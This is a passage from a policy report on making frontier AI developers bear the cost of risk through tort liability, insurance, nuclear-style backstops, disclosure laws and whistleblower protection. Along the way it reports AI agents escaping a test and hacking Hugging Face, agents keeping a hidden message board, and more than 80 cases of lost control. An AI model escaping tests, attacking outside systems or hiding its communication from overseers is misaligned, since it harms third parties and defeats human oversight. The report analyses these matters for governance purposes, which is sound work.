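Negligence does not always have this advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, find that it can lead to less care than strict liability in a more realistic model. They also distinguish between defendants who cannot pay and defendants who escape a lawsuit, because the two have different incentives. If a developer can pay in full but escapes half the time, reducing the harm from an accident from 600 to 400 saves it an average of 100 per accident. If it never escapes but has only 400, the same reduction saves it nothing, because it loses all its money either way.

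Shavell (2005) adds that judgment-proof parties engage in dangerous activities too often. Governments can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets.

The largest AI developers could pay for many accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but victims could still be unable to collect all they are owed. A company can place a risky activity in a subsidiary that owns very little. A company with a high valuation may also hold far less in cash, and investors would lower that valuation after a disaster, just when victims were trying to collect. Some disasters would cost more than any company is worth.

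### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability should be the main restraint on frontier AI. He worked mostly on climate law and policy when Filan (2024) interviewed him for *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and he treats AI risk much as an economist treats pollution, as a cost that whoever creates it should bear. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in US law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages.

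Weil would close the first gap with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger already have to pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. A judge might doubt that AI is uncommon, since millions of people use it, but only a few companies train frontier models.

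Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. In the same Noema article, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance coverage. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Weil calls these uninsurable risks, and argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they make up most of the expected harm from AI.

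His remedy is to charge developers for the uninsurable risk when a smaller accident brings them to court. Suppose a developer with assets of 400 gains 25 by moving fast, but doing so creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does 20 in damage and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does 30,000. On average, the accident costs society 2 and the disaster costs it 30. But because the developer can't pay more than its assets, it expects to pay only 2 for the accident and 0.4 for the disaster, far less than it gains.

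Under Weil's scheme, the court hearing the small-accident case adds punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. The small accident happens one time in ten, so the court has to add 300 to charge the developer 30 on average. The developer now expects to pay a little over 32, so it chooses to take care. In general, if *U* is the expected uninsurable harm and *q* is the probability that an accident leads to a successful claim, the punitive award should be *U*/*q*.

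If victims win only half their cases, the award has to rise to 600, which is more than the developer owns, so punitive damages can also run into the judgment-proof problem. The version of the plan in Harvard College's (2026) advertisement for a February talk by Weil therefore also requires insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

The award of 300 is also 15 times the compensation of 20. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation. It is uncertain whether a statute explaining the purpose of larger awards would persuade the court to allow them.

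### How well the proposal stands up

Courts would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In the example, an expert who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would recommend punitive damages of 30, and one who put it at 1 in 100 would recommend 3,000. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has raised a related objection, that people do not yet fully understand AI or agree on norms for it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that this makes liability indispensable, because liability can work even when people disagree about the risks. A developer that thinks its model is safe expects to pay little and can carry on.

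This is a good defence of compensation, where the court only has to value damage that somebody has suffered, but a weaker defence of punitive damages for uninsurable risk, where the court has to settle the disagreement itself. The most optimistic developer may also be the least deterred, even though it may well be the one taking the greatest risks.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making disasters less likely. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company would then lead to a much larger award than a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because controls that would have stopped that agent might also stop a more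 capable one from escaping. The adjustment is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate this reduction in risk. Developers would also pay nothing under the scheme if a disaster came without a smaller accident before it.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove causation. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help plan an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal would have managed without it, or that the criminal alone is to blame. Courts could shift the burden of proof to a developer that failed to keep adequate records. An outside auditor's report might help either side.

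Delay weakens deterrence too. If the fast developer in the two-developer example pays five years after the accident, and values money at 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait, its expected payment of 30 is worth less than 19 to it today, so it chooses speed again. Courts can correct for this by adding interest from the date of the injury, but interest will not deter a developer that expects either to dominate the market or to be bankrupt before the case ends. Judges also take years to settle how old rules apply to a new technology, although a legislature can do so in one statute.

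Open-weight models are an especially hard case because their developers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't watch what users do or withdraw it. If the developer had to pay for everything that strangers did with a copy, it might never publish another model, and researchers and small companies would lose a cheap tool. But an exemption would reward developers for giving up control of a dangerous model. Courts could instead hold the developer liable only for the harm that publication made more likely, though this is difficult to prove. They could do little about a foreign developer with no assets within their reach.

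Finally, strict liability can stop useful work. Suppose the agent test, worth $3 million to its developer and causing $4 million of damage, also taught other companies lessons worth $2 million. Society would gain $1 million overall, but strict liability would still deter the developer from running the test, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. A negligence rule would let the test go ahead. Governments could keep strict liability and subsidise research that benefits others, although they would have to identify that research. The objection is strongest for work that benefits many people and carries little risk of disaster, and weakest for a race in which most of one developer's gain is another's loss.

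These difficulties affect how much governments should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators can set and enforce rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it deserves the central role because it directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. He has the better argument about frequent harms that a developer can afford to pay for. For a rare disaster, his scheme requires a court to estimate the same risks that a regulator would have to assess, and the court does so only after something has gone wrong.

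### US law in December 2026

The United States has not adopted Weil's proposal, and no federal statute settles when a developer must pay for what its agents do. Wang and Godoy report that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, calls it an open question whether strict liability or negligence applies. The company also warns that its contractual limits on liability might not hold up against claims over autonomous agents. Such limits would seldom bind an outsider like Hugging Face, which signed no contract with the developer whose agents attacked it.

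The public interest group's lawsuit against OpenAI may resolve some of these questions. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) treats the suit and Anthropic's warning as parts of one unsettled question. But the group is seeking a court order to stop further hacking, so even a victory might not establish how much a developer owes its victims.

State governments have brought many of the other cases. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. A few states have sued or are considering suing over agents that intruded into other companies' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*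 (2026). The states have generally relied on consumer protection laws. In November, New York announced a unit that will enforce its AI laws and appears to be the first state team devoted solely to AI.

Consumer protection law lets states act without waiting for a new statute, and a state can often prove deception without tracing an injury to a particular fault in a model. But it penalises dangerous products indirectly, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by saying less about safety as well as by making its product safer.

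The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that AI agents "escape" control, and has suggested that responsibility lies with developers or with the users who instruct the agents. He is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Under its main statute, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates that order, so the investigation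 may initially produce more information than deterrence.

The Justice Department set up its own task force on November 5, whose name includes "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI of any kind. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, said that companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

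STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026) explains that the guidance creates no new crime, but prosecutors already consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. A company with good controls can therefore expect more leniency if something goes wrong, which gives it a reason to pay for those controls beforehand. This incentive is only as strong as the threat of prosecution. The main federal anti-hacking statute mostly punishes deliberate intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

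Some members of Congress want to strengthen the threat of liability. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. An earlier bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

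Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his position on liability on November 30 (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes federal safety rules for frontier AI and says that they should not weaken tort liability. He argues that companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", in proportion to their fault, and that following the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits. He also rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient.

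Amodei's position is less demanding than Weil's. Under it, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for any harm it still caused, so tort law would give it no financial reason to run fewer agents or train its next model later. Amodei would rely on regulation to control the pace. But he forgoes the immunity from lawsuits that companies often seek from regulators in return for obeying the rules.

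### European law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Negligence claims in the European Union therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

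The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the new version into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, but the victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

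These rules reduce the problem of causation for consumers, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes at all. A European company that suffered a break-in like Hugging Face's would have to rely on other law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects hobbyists more clearly than companies that publish open-weight models as part of their business.

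The directive compensates victims and does not provide for punitive damages, so it cannot make a developer pay for a disaster that has not happened. Makers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. AI models often behave in ways that surprise the people who train them, so the defence could weaken the incentive that strict liability gives developers to look for unknown dangers.

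## Insurance as a price on risk

A court makes a developer pay after an accident, while an insurer charges a premium beforehand in return for covering damages the developer may later owe. If the premium rises with the danger, carelessness costs the developer money even in years without an accident.

### From risk to premium

An insurer first assesses the applicant. It might ask an AI developer how it isolates agents during tests, and hire hackers to check the answer. It then sets a price:

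premium = expected loss + costs + margin for uncertainty

The premium covers the expected loss, which is what the insurer will have to pay out on average. It also covers costs, including salaries and a return for investors, and a margin in case the insurer has underestimated the risk. The policy sets conditions, such as keeping monitors switched on during dangerous tests, and the insurer may inspect the developer during the year. After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke a condition, and it can raise the premium at the next renewal.

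Insurers do this work for their own benefit. According to a post for the Institute for Law & AI, lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and an insurer that has already sold a policy saves money on every claim it prevents.

In the two-developer example, a fast developer whose victims win half their cases owes them 30 on average, and a careful one owes nothing. If an insurer covers the whole loss and adds 5 to every policy for costs and margin, a careful developer pays 5 and a fast one pays 35. A developer gains 25 by moving fast but pays 30 more for insurance, so both developers choose care.

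Full cover has the same effect on a developer with only 400 in assets, which liability alone would not deter. The insurer would have to pay the full 600 in damages, so it charges 30 more for speed regardless of the developer's assets. But the developer has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, because it would pay to cover losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

All this assumes that the insurer can tell a careful developer from a fast one. If it can't, it charges both the same premium. A developer with plenty of assets, who would otherwise have been careful for fear of lawsuits, can then buy full cover and go fast. Even if the insurer recognises a fast developer in four cases out of five, the extra 30 becomes 24 on average, and going fast is profitable again.

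### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. For example, an insured developer could pass an inspection in January and switch off its monitors in June. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the client must pay. In the two-developer example, an insurer that could not observe speed at all would need a deductible above 500 to deter a developer from moving fast, which would leave less than 100 of the loss insured. A developer with 400 in assets could not pay that deductible.

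Monitoring works better, but it requires the insurer to see what happens inside the company. The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in were on OpenAI's own systems. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes how little insurers can observe. Gregory Allen wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes one of his proposals. He cites a 2025 survey in which insurers at Lloyd's of London admitted that they collected little data on how clients used AI. Insurers have even less information when a developer restricts access to its most dangerous model.

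Correlated losses, which strike many clients at once, are a separate difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, annual claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies run the same AI model and one fault hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion and must charge its clients for keeping that money available.

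A policy sold to the model's developer has the same problem, because a single fault could lead thousands of victims to claim. Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, but reinsurers also depend on losses being spread out.

Insurers also lack data on past losses. Allen's examples of AI losses and claims range from 812 Canadian dollars, over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies often record AI losses under headings such as cyber or product liability, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates reported incidents and that lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. Insurers cannot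 use these incidents or lawsuits to estimate how often an agent will break out of a test.

When data is missing, insurers add a larger margin for uncertainty, but the incentive suffers more because they can't tell which precautions prevent losses. An insurer can't justify a discount for a monitoring system without knowing whether it works. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an annual exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. This could help them estimate the cost of an AI disaster, but it wouldn't provide data on how often disasters occur.

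### The market in 2026

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes from general liability policies any cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

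Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* instead reports 2,369 as the number already in force, out of 4,078 filing records that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found up to July 31. Both figures count regulatory filings, not customers who have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for example, has obtained the option to use an AI exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to do so.

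Most AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. The broker Aon puts the share at more than 90 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent cover compensates victims, but it gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk, because the insurer has not priced it.

A few insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, is backed by Lloyd's and offers the same maximum. AIUC comes closest to the full mechanism of assessment, conditions and monitoring. It requires clients to be certified against its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. From January 2027, another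 insurer, Cowbell, will sell policies to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

These limits are tiny compared with the potential liabilities of a frontier developer. In the two-developer example, a policy that paid at most 50 would add only 2.5 to a fast developer's premium. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. That is three times what Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for, but a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

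According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but people who sell AI insurance agree with this one. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anybody sold it.

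Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars whom Allen cites, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that a specialist market will grow. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist. He considers errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but finds it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once or have no clear culprit. Those harder cases include the disasters that matter most in a race between frontier developers.

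### Do insurers make their clients safer?

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue from history that insurers reduce risk. In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged people to build in brick. US insurers later funded a laboratory to test electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute for road safety. Trout and colleagues say this institute contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. But much of that fall came before 1959, and better roads, medicine and federal rules also contributed. All three work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

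Cyber insurance is a closer parallel, because it also covers a fast-changing technology whose faults are hard to see from outside. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as a success. Insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and reduce premiums for good answers. But a client can fill in a questionnaire without becoming any harder to hack, so the questionnaires alone don't show that insurance improves security.

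Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025. According to Allen's summary, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and that the insurers' requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms that clients paid to hackers, which may have financed further attacks. Paying a ransom can be the cheapest way to settle one client's claim even if it endangers other companies, and an insurer has a financial reason to prevent that harm only to the extent that it has to pay for it.

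Allen blames missing infrastructure. Cyber insurers could not inspect their clients' systems, did not pool incident data and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. He wants governments to provide all three for AI. His explanation is plausible, but better information would not by itself stop insurers from competing by demanding less of their clients. A strict insurer keeps its customers only if its demands prevent enough claims to pay for a lower premium, or if the law stops its rivals from demanding less. Cyber insurance's record is therefore a reason to doubt that a growing AI insurance market will make developers safer without further rules.

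### How the United States insures nuclear power

Governments have dealt with uninsurable disasters before. In 1957, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations on their own, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of an accident into layers.

The first layer is private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires $500 million of cover per site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024, as the American Nuclear Society notes.

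If the damage exceeds $500 million, the other reactor owners help to pay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts each reactor's contribution at up to about $158 million, and the NRC counted 95 reactors in the scheme. Their combined contribution could therefore reach about $15 billion, or $15.5 billion with the first layer. A permitted surcharge of 5 per cent for legal costs brings the total to just over $16 billion. Owners contribute only after an accident, so no fund of that size exists beforehand.

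The owners owe nothing above that total. The statute commits Congress only to reviewing the accident and deciding what further compensation to provide, although Allen describes the federal government as backing both layers.

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurer |
| Next $15 billion or so | All reactor owners, in equal shares per reactor |
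| Anything more | Nobody automatically; Congress decides |

The scheme gives victims access to more money than most owners could pay alone, but it weakens each owner's incentive to be careful. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The insurer pays $500 million, and reactor owners share the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The owner that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as careful owners, although it also loses the reactor. If the accident does $100 billion of damage, the industry and its insurers pay only about 16 per cent of it.

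The cap weakens incentives more for owners who could have paid more without it. An owner with $3 billion in assets could not have paid for most of a $100 billion disaster anyway. A company with $50 billion in assets would be far better off with the cap than under ordinary liability, so the cap would subsidise its risk-taking. The largest AI developers may be closer to the second case.

Reactor owners who share the bill for an accident have a reason to watch each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, though fear of stricter regulation may explain this better than the insurance scheme does. Nuclear safety also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down, so the record of US reactors is weak evidence of what insurance could achieve alone.

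An equal split would work badly in the two-developer example. If both developers shared every loss equally, going fast would add 15 to a developer's own bill and 15 to its rival's. Each developer would gain 25 from going fast and pay only 15 for it, so both would go fast. An AI version would need to charge riskier developers more, which again requires somebody to identify them.

### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

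Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance on the nuclear industry's model. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. A mandate would solve the problem of the developer with assets of 400 by making it pay a premium based on the full 600.

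The main obstacle to requiring insurance is that insurers don't yet sell enough of it. If Congress required $10 billion of cover at once, developers might be unable to buy it and have to stop work. They might instead use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using them. A captive relies on the developer's own money, so it adds no independent scrutiny unless it passes some of the risk to an outside reinsurer. A workable mandate would have to limit the use of captives, start near the amount of cover that insurers already sell, and rise as the market grew.

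Compulsory cover also gives insurers power over who may develop AI. If only one insurer is willing to cover frontier models, its refusal amounts to a ban, and control over who develops AI is centralised in a private company. Competition between insurers prevents this because a rejected developer can try another, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient insurer. Insurers that would lose their own money in an accident have some reason not to be too lenient.

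A government backstop could increase the supply of insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks above a certain size. The Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* reports that Congress has renewed the programme four times and that it expires at the end of 2027. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that the market is unlikely to deal with correlated cyber losses by itself or quickly enough.

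Allen proposes a backstop for AI, and prefers the layered nuclear scheme to the terrorism programme as a model. He draws on a July 2026 report by AIUC, insurers and researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The report warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard. For AI, it sketches a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, far more than a reactor owner does, so they would have a stronger reason to police one another.

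Allen also identifies a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Reactors are at known locations, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that no single regulator supervises. This is a serious problem for insuring businesses that use AI, but it matters less for accidents during a developer's own tests, because frontier developers are about as easy to identify as reactor owners.

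He is less convincing when he says a backstop would cost nothing if the disaster never came, because a free backstop changes developers' behaviour beforehand. In the two-developer example, if the government promised to pay everything above 400, the insurer would charge a fast developer only 20 more than a careful one, and both developers would choose to move fast. To restore the incentive, the government would have to charge the fast developer the missing 10, so it would need to estimate the risk of the disasters that private insurers find hardest to price.

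For this reason Allen would delay the backstop until better data exist. His first proposal is a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. He also wants federal and state officials to review the new exclusions and to make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Finally, he would have governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, the idea Fathom promotes. His stated aim is to speed up the adoption of AI as well as to manage its risks. Cheaper insurance could increase total risky activity even if each developer took more care.

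## Disclosure, whistleblowers and outside auditors

Victims, regulators, investors and insurers often cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Governments can try to bring it out by requiring developers to report it, protecting employees who reveal it, or sending in outside auditors.

### How information becomes pressure

A disclosure rule gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the developer publishes or reports what happened and somebody independent checks whether the account is true and complete. Customers, investors, courts or regulators must then respond in a way that hurts the developer.

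Reporting is often late or incomplete. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed many of their agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers had found them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency. Two months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered.

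Outside checks on a company can fail even when the investigator has legal powers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with his office, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The response to disclosure is often the weakest part. A customer who buys a coding tool cares whether it works, and loses little if the maker's test agents attack a stranger. Investors care about such an attack only as far as it threatens the share price. Because both groups respond mainly to dangers that affect them, the externality remains even when everyone is well informed, and courts and regulators have to deal with the harm to others.

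The two-developer example shows how an auditor that leaves breaches unreported can make a fine ineffective. Speed gains a developer 25, so a fine of 50 deters it only if the authorities punish more than half of all breaches. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of breaches but reports only half of those, because it does not want to lose the client. Even if the regulator fines every developer that the auditor reports, the chance of a fine is 40 per cent and the expected penalty is 20, so both developers stay fast. Better testing would not solve this, because an auditor that found every breach but still reported only half would raise the expected penalty to 25, which only equals the gain from speed. To deter the developers, an auditor that finds 80 per cent of breaches has to report more than five-eighths of what it finds.

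### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Publication rules usually miss risks from internal use, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than through a product on sale.

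SB 53 built on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from outside experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also help legislators write better rules later.

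This arrangement gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to keep a particular monitor running during every dangerous test can be fined for breaking that promise, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate monitoring". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Unless officials require specific commitments, the law may penalise the developers that make them.

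The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer would not spend $2 million on a precaution just to avoid one such fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Several violations could add up to more, and a public finding might help victims who sue, but the fine alone is small for companies that raise billions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

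Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. The act requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes these as compliance audits and says they begin in 2028. A compliance audit can establish whether a company did what it promised, but a developer with an undemanding framework can pass one without being safe. Federal law could also displace all three states' rules before the Illinois audits begin.

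### Which incidents a developer must report

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York allows 72 hours.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Most of the incidents it lists involve death or bodily injury, a bar that Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls high. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but one category does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' hidden message board might qualify, but the developer judges that first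 and has an interest in deciding that it does not.

A lower reporting threshold would give officials more warnings, but also more reports of trivial incidents. If developers had to report every time an agent tried a forbidden command, officials could miss the serious cases among thousands of minor ones. A rule that covered any agent reaching a computer outside the test would have covered the Hugging Face attack and produced far fewer reports.

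The duty to report also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring, as OpenAI had in July, has less to report. If every report invites a lawsuit, a developer may prefer not to look for incidents. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring monitoring as well as reporting, and by treating companies more leniently for failures they report themselves than for failures outsiders expose.

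The California Legislature's text of SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders learn little from the reports that developers do file. Secrecy has advantages because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it, and a company may write more frankly for an official than for its rivals. It also stops competitors from learning about a developer's capabilities, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. But customers and investors cannot respond to reports they never see. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers will not be able to tell which developers were careless.

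### Employees who speak up

Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May, two months before anyone outside the company knew about it. Letting employees report such things safely makes detection more likely and costs the state almost nothing.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless.

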